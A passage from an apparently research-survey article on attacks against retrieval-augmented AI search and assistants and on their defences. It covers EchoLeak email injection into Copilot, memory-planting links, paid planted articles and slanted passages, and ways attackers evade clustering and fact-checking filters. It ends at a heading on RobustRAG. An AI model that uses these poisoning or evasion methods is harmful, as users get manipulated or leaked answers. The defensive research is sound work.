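Developers put particular effort into safety on medical topics, so models may resist falsehoods better there. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 27 general questions about treatments and 22 about COVID-19. The study used real web documents that human assessors had already judged helpful or harmful for each question, along with misleading documents written by language models. The most damaging of these misleading documents were written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

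The table shows how often each model's answer agreed with the medical evidence when the prompt contained one document.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-5, general | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 86% | 89% | 86% |
| Helpful | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Harmful web document | 43% | 80% | 38% | 70% |
| Written from scratch to mislead | 3% | 31% | 4% | 19% |

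One misleading document cut GPT-5's accuracy on the general questions from 82% to 3%. The figures without a document are uncertain by about 15 points either way because there were few questions, but that can't explain such a large fall. Both models did better on COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because developers trained models more thoroughly on a subject that attracted a lot of misinformation. If so, the protection may not extend to less publicised treatments.

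The user's wording also affected accuracy. Given a harmful web document on a general question, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 51% of the time when the question leaned towards the correct answer and 33% of the time when it leaned towards the wrong one.

In these tests, the model had no other document to consult. Amirshahi and colleagues found that adding helpful evidence to the same prompt could preserve accuracy. This agrees with the results for guiding passages, because assessors had selected the helpful documents for being correct, credible and useful. The top genuine passage in an ordinary search has not been checked in this way and may not answer the question.

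### Slanted selections of true statements

The attacks described so far all depend on a false claim, which an operator could in principle detect by checking facts. An attacker who wants to influence an opinion may not need a false claim. Suppose someone asks whether the bridge was worth building, and five planted passages accurately describe its cost overruns and long closures. Equally accurate passages about the trade it brought rank sixth and lower. The answer will probably be unfavourable, even though every sentence in the prompt is true.

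Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, studied an attack of this kind in which the attacker only adds new passages to the collection. A language model writes several passages with different views on a question, the attacker picks one with an extreme view, and the model writes more that take the same side and keep to the facts. An earlier attack, Topic-FlipRAG, required the attacker to edit documents already in the collection, and it measurably shifted the opinions of people who read the answers.

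To choose the extreme passage, the attacker uses a polarisation score:

PS(d) = u · E(d)

Here E(d) is the vector of passage d, and u is the direction along which passages with different views on the question vary most. Passages on opposite sides of a debate tend to lie at opposite ends of this direction. On 350 passages about 50 questions, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition. Wu and Saxena define the bias in a retrieved set as the change in its average score:

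B = (average PS with the attack) − (average PS without it)

One study used 452 controversial questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. About 87% of the planted passages were both closer to the question than the genuine ones and slanted in the intended direction. The bias in the retrieved text carried over to the answers of all three models tested, including GPT-4.1. The prompt included an instruction to think critically about the passages, but such an instruction gives little protection when the passages contain no false statement to reject.

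Fact-checking also failed when Wu and Saxena ran an automatic checker on each sentence of the planted and genuine passages. The checker could not reach a verdict on about 70% of the sentences in each group. Of the rest, it supported 73% to 79% in the planted passages, depending on which side those passages took, and 63% in the genuine ones. A filter based on this checker would probably remove more genuine text than planted text.

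The planted passages may not have been entirely accurate, since the checker rejected at least a fifth of the sentences it could assess. Wu and Saxena attribute these rejections to checker errors and to sentences that make sense only in context, which is plausible because the checker also rejected many genuine sentences.

An unslanted answer is also hard to define. Wu and Saxena avoid the question by measuring change from the answer the system would have given without the attack. By that standard, someone who secretly planted passages to balance a one-sided collection would also count as an attacker.

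## Manipulation of AI search and workplace assistants in use

The experiments described so far mostly used fixed collections and a retriever and prompt chosen by the researchers. An attacker outside the laboratory can't inspect the ranking system and has to deal with an index that keeps changing, but can try as often as needed. Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve private mailboxes, the stored memory of AI assistants, and the open web.

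### An email written for many questions

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their own material, including mailboxes and files (Aim Security, on the Cato Networks website, 2025). Anyone who can send an employee an email can therefore add a document to what Copilot searches. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw they called EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Copilot expose sensitive internal data to an attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

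The email carried hidden instructions, but Copilot first had to retrieve it. When Chang and colleagues planted instructions that had nothing in common with the question, the retriever never returned them. An outsider rarely knows what an employee will ask. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes two ways to make retrieval more likely. The attacker could send many separate emails, or one long email that the system would split into passages on many likely subjects. Splitting usually weakens an attack document, but here it lets one document match many questions.

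Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack also got past a classifier Microsoft had built to catch planted instructions. According to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 and found related problems in May. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June, and it said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what an attacker could have done to a widely used product, not of an actual theft.

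### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants store a user's preferences and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using this memory to promote themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

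Microsoft researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such requests from 31 companies. All were real businesses, some of them in health and finance. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools whose makers advertised them as a way to get more citations from AI.

The user's click put these companies' text into the assistant, so they didn't need to write to an index or outrank other documents. Once stored in memory, the text looks like the user's own preference, which may give it more authority than a retrieved passage. But Microsoft counted attempts rather than changes in recommendations, and it reports that the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time. Its defences include filters for known attack patterns and a settings page for inspecting and deleting memories. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred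 in Copilot.

### A false page about hot dogs

Anyone with a website can offer documents to AI search services, which search the web and write answers with links to sources. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one page could change those answers. Germain published an article on a personal website about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs, citing a supposed contest in South Dakota. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site gets little traffic. By the next day, ChatGPT and Gemini were presenting Germain as a hot-dog-eating champion.

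Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost no one searches for the subject, which makes it easy to dominate. The false page probably did not have to compete with any genuine page or rival claim. The test shows that a search service may accept a single unsupported source, but it does not show that one page can outweigh good evidence.

Germain's follow-up in May, *Google's AI is being manipulated* (2026), republished by QOSHE, says that companies were already abusing the same weakness "on a massive scale". Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, though Google says this only clarifies existing rules. The trade publication PPC Land notes that, in the past, Google has introduced spam rules before it had systems to enforce them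 at scale.

### Generative engine optimisation

Writing pages so that AI search will cite them is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) says the term originally meant rewriting a page to make it more visible in answers generated from a given set of sources. Much GEO is harmless. For example, a shop that states its refund period in one clear sentence helps its customers. It also helps the model, much as the guiding passages did in Su and colleagues' experiments.

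In *Can It Reach the Generator*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "white-hat" GEO, which rewrites content, from "black-hat" GEO, which plants instructions for the model. But a page can mislead without planted instructions. The clear headings and confident statistics used in white-hat GEO also work for invented claims, and a company can pay for posts that look independent. Whether such a page is manipulative depends on whether its claims are true and whether readers can tell who is behind it. A search service can't easily check either from the text.

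Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) surveyed this market in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They found 13 companies that advertised GEO or closely related services, with prices for English-language customers from $29 to $2,500 a month. According to their table, all 13 offered to write content and six offered to spread it across several platforms, although the text gives 11 and three. The companies' own claims are weak evidence that these services work. *What Drives AI Citations* mentions a benchmark in which most methods of this kind were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search engine optimisation still worked.

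The researchers also bought one vendor's cheapest option. They invented a medical imaging technique, checked that no AI search service had information on it, and paid the vendor $14. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, from accounts that had previously posted on other subjects. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

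### Planting articles for ten search services

In its main experiment, in March 2026, the Fudan group put 120 questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and DeepSeek, and recorded which websites the answers cited. On average, eight of a service's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms, and found neither step very difficult on 15 of them.

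They then wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion that was already widely discussed. They published each article on nine platforms that the services often cited. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. The table shows the results for the first week.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
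|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Matter of opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages make the attack look more successful because they include only the services that cited an article, and only from the first day they did so. Of all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Liu and colleagues recorded 16 citations on the opinion topic, or about 5% of that topic's answers if the answers were split evenly among the three topics.

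Existing coverage probably explains part of the gap between topics, but it can't explain all of it, since the invented product had no more earlier coverage than the invented concept. The questions also differed. Someone who asks which product to buy can get an answer from pages about real competitors, but only the planted articles could define the invented concept.

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics and three articles on each. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. One topic had no effect on any service, while the most successful affected eight of the ten services. As with the hot dogs, these topics had no correct answer for the articles to overcome. The experiment therefore measures how easily new text gets into answers, and its rates are not comparable to the attack success rates in poisoning studies.

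The researchers invented six further topics and published between one and 20 articles on each, all on the Chinese platform Sohu. Publishing more articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns.

| Articles on the topic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations across ten services | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

The second article was associated with the largest gain per article, as was the second planted text in the PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions. But each column covers a different topic, so some of the differences may be unrelated to the number of articles.

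### The Pravda network and questions that few others answer

A dispute about Russian disinformation also centres on the effect of volume. Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), an earlier report by the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people. Flooding the web so that false claims enter a model's training data or search results has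 become known as LLM grooming.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less of a problem. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions based on known Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda did not endorse its claim, but about a third of those presented its version as one of the "conflicting reports".

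All 34 citations came in response to very specific questions. NewsGuard had written the questions behind 14 of them, and the researchers had based the rest on details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that such citations usually result from a data void, a subject with little reliable coverage, rather than from successful grooming. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, publishing too little of its method, and counting answers that flagged a false claim as disinformation.

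The two explanations are harder to separate than the dispute suggests. If a propaganda site invents an incident at a laboratory, no reliable outlet will have reported on it, so the site both creates the data void and fills it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research which found that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. Lawfare describes how a story that has saturated fringe outlets can spread to other websites, where an AI system may pick it up without citing the original source.

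Citations would not reveal that kind of influence. Only four answers in Alyukov and colleagues' test used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the 21 false answers must have had another basis, possibly training data, other websites or the model's own errors. The study is good evidence that the network had little visible effect on answers about well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence about whether the number of articles matters, because it did not compare obscure claims that had few copies with equally obscure claims that had many.

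In *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products or which regional websites they have. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Smaller brands were the most affected, which fits the idea of a data void, since fewer genuine pages mention them. The test doesn't show whether the scammers wrote their pages for chatbots or for ordinary search engines.

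### What changes outside the laboratory

Many tests of GEO attacks put the altered document straight into the prompt. Yin and colleagues instead ran seven published attacks on Amazon product listings through a retriever, a reranker and a language model. When the attacked listing originally ranked tenth, about a fifth of the attacks failed at the retriever because the added text made the listing match the query less well. Attacks that used the model's parameters to find effective strings of words succeeded less than 2% of the time in the full system. Persuasive text that a language model had written and refined succeeded much more often.

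Fixed instructions to the model pushed the listing out of the retriever's top ten about 40% of the time. But when the retriever's results were held constant, the same instructions raised the listing from tenth place to about fourth, because the reranker was itself a language model and followed them. The smaller rerankers in Yang and colleagues' tests had not been trained to follow instructions, which may be why they stopped most attacks of this type. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of reranker a service uses therefore can't tell whether an instruction will help or hurt. Yin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model known to be easy to attack, so the surviving attacks may do worse against a large commercial service.

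Live indexes also vary in how quickly they reflect changes to the web. In the Fudan experiment, Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days to start. The researchers deleted all their articles after day 11, but Doubao was still citing them on day 15, when the experiment ended. A misleading page may therefore keep appearing in answers for some time after it is removed from the web.

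The retrievers in most laboratory tests score only the text, but a web search service can also consider where the text appeared. To test how much the site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of closely matched articles. They published one article from each pair on a platform that AI search often cited and the other on a platform that it rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform showed up first every time. When the researchers published 40 posts on their own website, no service cited any of them within a week.

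That result seems to contradict Germain's success with a personal website. Germain's site may have had an established history, or the hot dog article may have had even less competition. The two tests also used different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that a site's reputation is decisive.

Reputation may also count for less in AI search than in traditional search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman (2026) compared results for 11,500 queries and found that Google's traditional search was significantly more likely than its AI Overviews or Gemini to retrieve popular websites and those of governments and universities. When reputation does help a page, it is often the reputation of the whole platform, which also helps pages written by strangers. The Fudan group bought 13 posts for $14, and the vendor put 11 of them on platforms that AI search already cited often.

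## Defences that filter, diversify and pack documents

A search service operator can't stop strangers from posting on large platforms, but can control which retrieved passages reach the model. Defences at this stage range from simple packing rules that require almost no computation to elaborate methods that call the language model several times before it answers.

### Duplicates, source limits and provenance

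Removing exact copies does not filter out PoisonedRAG's texts, because each is written separately. A near-duplicate filter compares the passages' vectors and keeps one passage from each group of very similar ones. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested ten defences on the same retrieved passages. A filter of this kind took less than half a millisecond per question and removed only about 4% of genuine passages.

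Even perfect deduplication would take away the benefit of repetition, including double counting, but leave one misleading passage to reach the model. For that reason, Zheng and colleagues planted only one text per question when they tested GRADA.

A limit on passages per source works against a long document that the system has split into many overlapping pieces. In OpenAI's file search, for example, a limit of two passages per document would leave 18 of the 20 places for other text. But it is hard to decide what counts as a source, because an attacker can spread a claim over several documents, accounts or websites. A limit per website would be harder to evade, but it would restrict a company whose answers all come from one handbook.

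Provenance is more useful when the attacker can't choose the source label, for example when a company's system records which account uploaded each file. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that rates how trustworthy a passage is based on its source's record. They don't present this as a detection result, because the source labels in their data gave away which documents were planted. Provenance offers little protection when an attacker adds a sentence to a trusted page, because the sentence inherits the page's good record.

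### Rewarding diversity

Maximal marginal relevance is a standard way to avoid repetition in search results. The system picks passages one at a time, and at each step takes the passage d with the highest value of

λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max_s sim(d, s)

Here q is the question, s runs over the passages already picked, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises similarity to any passage already picked. With λ = 1, the rule is ordinary ranking by relevance.

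The bridge example here uses λ = 0.5 and two misleading passages that score 0.83 and 0.82. The passage scoring 0.83 is selected first because it has the highest score and there are no selected passages for it to resemble. The table compares the candidates for second place.

| Candidate | Score | Similarity to the first misleading passage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second misleading passage, nearly a copy | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.410 − 0.475 = −0.065 |
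| Passage A, which gives 1931 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.390 − 0.300 = 0.090 |
| Second misleading passage, reworded | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.410 − 0.275 = 0.135 |

A scores well above the near-copy, so the correct date reaches the model. But if the attacker varies the wording of the second misleading passage until its similarity to the first falls to 0.55, that passage scores above A. This is geometrically possible without losing relevance, because two passages with cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.82 to the question can have a similarity to each other as low as 0.36.

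The rule also lowers the value of genuine passages that agree with each other. Suppose A has already been chosen, and B, which also gives 1931, has a similarity of 0.85 to A. B's value is then 0.370 − 0.425 = −0.055. C doesn't mention the date, but if its similarity to both chosen passages is 0.60, its value is 0.055 and it is chosen before B. If D and E are as distinct as C, they take the last two of the five places and B is left out. The prompt then contains one statement of each date. Ordinary ranking with a single misleading passage would have kept both statements of 1931.

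### Ranking passages by mutual support

GRADA does nearly the opposite and promotes passages that resemble one another, on the assumption that genuine passages on a subject have a lot in common. The best-performing version works as follows:

1. The system retrieves ten passages when it needs five, so that up to five planted ones can't form a majority.
2. It gives each pair of passages i and j a link with weight w_ij = max( sim(i, j) − α [ sim(i, q) + sim(j, q) ], 0 ), with α = 0.4. The subtracted term penalises passages for resembling the question.
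3. Every passage starts with an equal score and repeatedly shares it among the passages it links to, as in PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages.
4. When the scores settle, the system keeps the top five.

With N passages, each round of step 3 computes

s_i = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ_j ( w_ij / Σ_k w_jk ) s_j

where d = 0.85 is the share of a passage's score that comes from its neighbours.

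In the bridge example, the link between the first misleading passage and A has weight 0.60 − 0.4 × (0.83 + 0.78), which is below zero, so GRADA removes the link. A and B keep a link of 0.85 − 0.4 × (0.78 + 0.74), or about 0.24, so they support each other, while a lone misleading passage gets no support from A. Two misleading near-copies, however, would have a link of 0.29, stronger than the one between A and B. Rewording them until their similarity is 0.55 would break that link, so the rewording that defeats maximal marginal relevance would lose the attacker support under GRADA.

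Zheng and colleagues tested GRADA with GPT-3.5-Turbo and one PoisonedRAG text per question. The ordinary reranker in the table is BGE, which scores only relevance.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 59.0% | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| Attack success, ordinary reranker | 56.6% | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| Attack success, GRADA | 10.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 64.3% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
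| Clean accuracy, GRADA | 50.0% | 62.0% | 75.3% |

GRADA needs no calls to the language model and added about 0.05 seconds per question. Its main drawback is a loss of 14 points in clean accuracy on HotpotQA, where the passages needed to answer a question can't support each other because they cover different subjects and have little in common. Without the penalty for resembling the question, attack success on HotpotQA stayed at 45% or more. The defence there therefore relies heavily on planted passages resembling the question, which an attacker may be able to avoid. Zheng and colleagues also report that GRADA gets weaker as the number of planted passages grows.

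### Looking for clusters, then for conflicts

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that several texts written for the same false answer tend to have very similar vectors. Its first stage divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster that is suspiciously tight. It also checks how many words a cluster's passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a planted one.

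In the second stage, the language model generates text about the question from what it learned in training. It compares this text with the remaining passages, groups the claims that agree, and discards those that conflict or are irrelevant. Finally, it decides whether its own knowledge or the retrieved passages are more reliable for answering the question.

The next table shows attack success for Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, when the attacker planted a single PoisonedRAG text.

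| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| First stage only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| Both stages | 13% | 11% | 12% |

Clustering alone did little because a single passage has no near-copies to form a cluster with. Zhou and colleagues expected this and designed the second stage to handle such cases. Clean accuracy with both stages was the same as with no defence on all three question sets. But the second stage, like a sceptical prompt, probably helps much less when the model learned nothing relevant in training.

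### Three checks in TRIS

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines checks aimed at different features of a planted passage. The system retrieves 50 passages, turns them into vectors with a different embedding model from the retriever's, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. It then compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and drops any passage where the overlap is above 0.8. In an optional third check, a language model answers the question without documents, and the system removes passages that strongly contradict that answer unless they contain evidence of a real update.

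With GPT-3.5-Turbo and five planted texts, the first two checks reduced attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Accuracy under attack on Natural Questions rose from 33% to 74%, close to the undefended system's 76% without an attack. The two checks took about 12 milliseconds.

Nearly all of this protection came from checking for the question at the front of the passage. On Natural Questions, that check alone cut attack success to 4%, while clustering alone left it at 33%. When Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question inside each planted text, an average of 4.97 of the five texts still reached the top 50, and attacks succeeded 32% of the time with the first two checks. The third check cut attack success to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

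On HotpotQA, adding the third check to the other two raised attack success from 12% to 31% against texts that begin with the question, because it removed genuine passages that the model needed to combine. Clustering also needs enough passages to work with. When the system retrieved only five instead of 50, the defence failed almost completely, with attack success of 85% to 93%.

### A second search in ShieldRAG

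*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the first set of passages only to decide what to search for next. It first removes passages that share either too few or suspiciously many words with the question. The model then reads each remaining passage separately and gives a candidate answer. For each candidate, the system writes a new query and searches again, leaving out the passages that produced the candidates. The model removes unsupported and conflicting claims from the new results, adds what it learned in training, and writes the final answer.

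In the bridge example, the system would search once for evidence about 1931 and once for evidence about 1938. The attacker would then need further passages that rank well in the second search.

Wei and colleagues planted five texts per question, each made by one of three attack methods chosen at random. Mixing the methods makes the texts less alike and therefore harder to catch by clustering. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

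| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Attack success, TrustRAG | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| Attack success, ShieldRAG | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy under attack, ShieldRAG | 57% | 77% | 80% |
| Accuracy with no retrieval at all | 56% | 81% | 82% |

ShieldRAG had the lowest attack success, and without an attack it was more accurate than the undefended system, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. But the last two rows are nearly the same, so under this attack the model would have done about as well by ignoring the documents. The test therefore provides little evidence about questions that the model can't answer from its training. Without the model's written-down knowledge, attack success on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 14%.

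The extra steps add model calls and slow down responses. ShieldRAG made nine calls to the model per question on average and took 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary RAG. TrustRAG made three calls and took about twice as long.

### Genuine passages that agree

A filter can confuse a group of planted passages with genuine passages about a well-documented fact, since in both cases several passages give the same answer. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's clustering stage removed 24% of genuine passages. A filter that looked for contradictions between passages and kept the largest consistent set removed 42%.

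*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across retrieved passages. At a balanced setting, it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary retrieved sets. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. The sample is small, but one would expect more false alarms on such sets from a method that treats agreement as suspicious.

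These filters may therefore be least reliable where the index has the best evidence. An operator could send flagged passages to a slower check or a human reviewer instead of deleting them, since the alarm alone can't show whether their agreement is genuine.

### A benchmark of attacks and defences

Comparisons by a defence's own designers tend to favour it, so independent tests are valuable. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks against seven defences on 15 sets of questions. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Nearly all of the five retrieved texts were planted.

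| Defence | PoisonedRAG: attack success | PoisonedRAG: accuracy | CorruptRAG, rewritten: attack success | CorruptRAG, rewritten: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG, a sceptical prompt | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
| RobustRAG, which reads passages separately | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

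The perplexity filter, which removes hard-to-predict text, failed because the planted texts are fluent. TrustRAG did far better than the other defences, but it may reduce accuracy in normal use. One of the 13 attacks, Phantom, never got its texts retrieved on this question set, so accuracy under Phantom is a rough measure of normal accuracy. The undefended system answered 99% of those questions correctly, compared with 82% for TrustRAG.

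The benchmark also tested a defence without a filter, in which the researchers added more texts containing the correct answers to the index in two steps. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%, while the rewritten CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. In the original index, most questions had only one passage with the correct answer among the top five. Additional correct passages compete for rank and give the model evidence against the false claim. Su and colleagues' guiding passages work in much the same way and have the same limits.

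### What filters detect

Kumar and Sahaym argue that many published results reflect how the researchers built their attack texts. Because PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the target question, a filter can learn to spot the question without detecting anything false. They confirmed that eight of 21 published defence evaluations used texts of this kind. Another five used texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or a repeated passage.

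When the question was deleted from the front of PoisonedRAG's texts and nothing else was changed, the retriever still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, a published filter that checks perplexity and similarity to the question, missed 76% of the texts without the question, up from 19% with it.

Text length made a similar difference. On a medical collection, TrustRAG's clustering stage caught every planted text until the researchers padded the texts to the length of genuine ones with shuffled, meaningless words. It then missed 83%. The test covered only this first stage, so the complete system might have caught some of the texts it missed.

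The padding also showed that a filter can score well on AUROC, a common measure, and still miss nearly all planted passages. AUROC is the probability that a filter rates a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter still had an AUROC of 0.953 on the padded texts, but at its normal threshold it missed 98.6% of them. It usually rated planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, but rarely suspicious enough to be removed. Resetting the threshold so that it removed 5% of genuine passages reduced the misses to 32%.

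An operator can't make that adjustment without knowing how often the filter removes genuine text. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report this rate for the threshold they used.

### Attackers who know the defence

Several papers test attackers who adapt to the filter. The ShieldRAG paper tests an attacker who knows the filter's thresholds and has up to ten attempts per question to rewrite the planted texts. The number of planted texts that survived the first filter rose from about 1.1 to 2.3 of five, and attack success on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. The paper does not test an attacker who also writes passages for the second search.

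*GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra passages, clusters them and prunes suspicious clusters. This reduced attack success from 76% to 6% when the attacker simply made the texts more varied, but only from 77% to 23% when the attacker knew how the method worked.

RAGDefender, another clustering method, performed well in the tests in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025). In one test, the attacker planted two passages for every genuine one and replaced words with synonyms to make the planted passages as dissimilar as possible, but succeeded only 12% of the time. In another, the attacker planted groups of passages that promoted different wrong answers, and succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. That attacker also lost the advantage of having all the planted passages agree.

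The filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) looks for passages that receive an unusual share of the model's attention. Attacks optimised against it succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The tests used questions on which existing attacks had worked against an undefended system, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a typical question.

All of these figures come from the defences' own designers, who may not have found the best way round them. Kumar and Sahaym reported a much worse result for their own filter, which let through 97.7% of the planted documents when the attacker knew about it.

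### Packing rules without test results

Most of the tested defences remove passages, and there is far less evidence on how to pack the ones that remain. For packing, Palanisamy and colleagues recommend requiring diversity, balancing sources, cutting text at meaningful boundaries and summarising text to fit the space. Their survey reports no test of these measures against an attack, and none of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined appears to include one.

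Cutting at meaningful boundaries means ending a passage at the end of a sentence or paragraph instead of wherever the budget runs out. In the example with a misleading passage of 1,700 tokens, the cut rule leaves A 300 tokens. Cutting at a boundary could save a sentence in A that would otherwise lose its last words, such as the date, but the misleading passage ahead of A would still take up 1,700 tokens. A cap on passage length would address that more directly, though Yu and colleagues' product listings show that attackers can adapt to shorter text.

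Summarising is riskier because a summary could keep the false claim and drop the evidence against it. Bala's test of compression shows that it can lose answers even when the index contains no malicious documents. Researchers could compare all four rules by running the same attack against each and measuring the evidence survival rate.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

When a filter fails, the operator needs to find the planted text and remove it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that uses a language model to identify which texts in the index caused a wrong answer. The system receives the question and the wrong answer when a user presses a feedback button. This requires someone to notice the error, which is least likely when the false answer is plausible.

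TRACE works before the model answers and doesn't require the false answer in advance. It calculates how strongly each word in a retrieved passage pushes the model towards the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". Words that are influential in several passages become candidates. TRACE then repeats the calculation with each candidate as the target and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across passages.

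With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TRACE caught 99% of attacks in 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 96% in 9 seconds for RAGForensics. On HotpotQA, TRACE caught 95% and RAGForensics 93%. TRACE also identified at least part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. Chen and colleagues tuned TRACE for detection in this comparison. At the balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary document sets.

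TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an operator who rents a commercial model can't run it on that model. Even at its most sensitive setting in the comparison, TRACE looks for words that recur in at least three passages, so it can't detect an attack that relies on a single passage. RAGForensics starts from the reported answer and doesn't need that repetition.

Tests of tracing methods, like tests of filters, can use planted texts that are easy to spot because they contain the target question. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents another tracing method, RAGOrigin. Kumar and Sahaym examined the data released with it and found the target question in all 500 planted texts and in none of the 9,500 genuine ones.

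## Defences that read documents separately and combine the answers

If a filter misses a misleading passage, the passage stays in the same prompt as the genuine ones and can change how the model reads them. For example, a passage claiming that older guides gave 1931 by mistake gives the model a reason to discount A and B. This can't happen if the model reads each passage on its own. The system then combines the separate answers, so a misleading passage can affect only one of them.

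### RobustRAG and the vote

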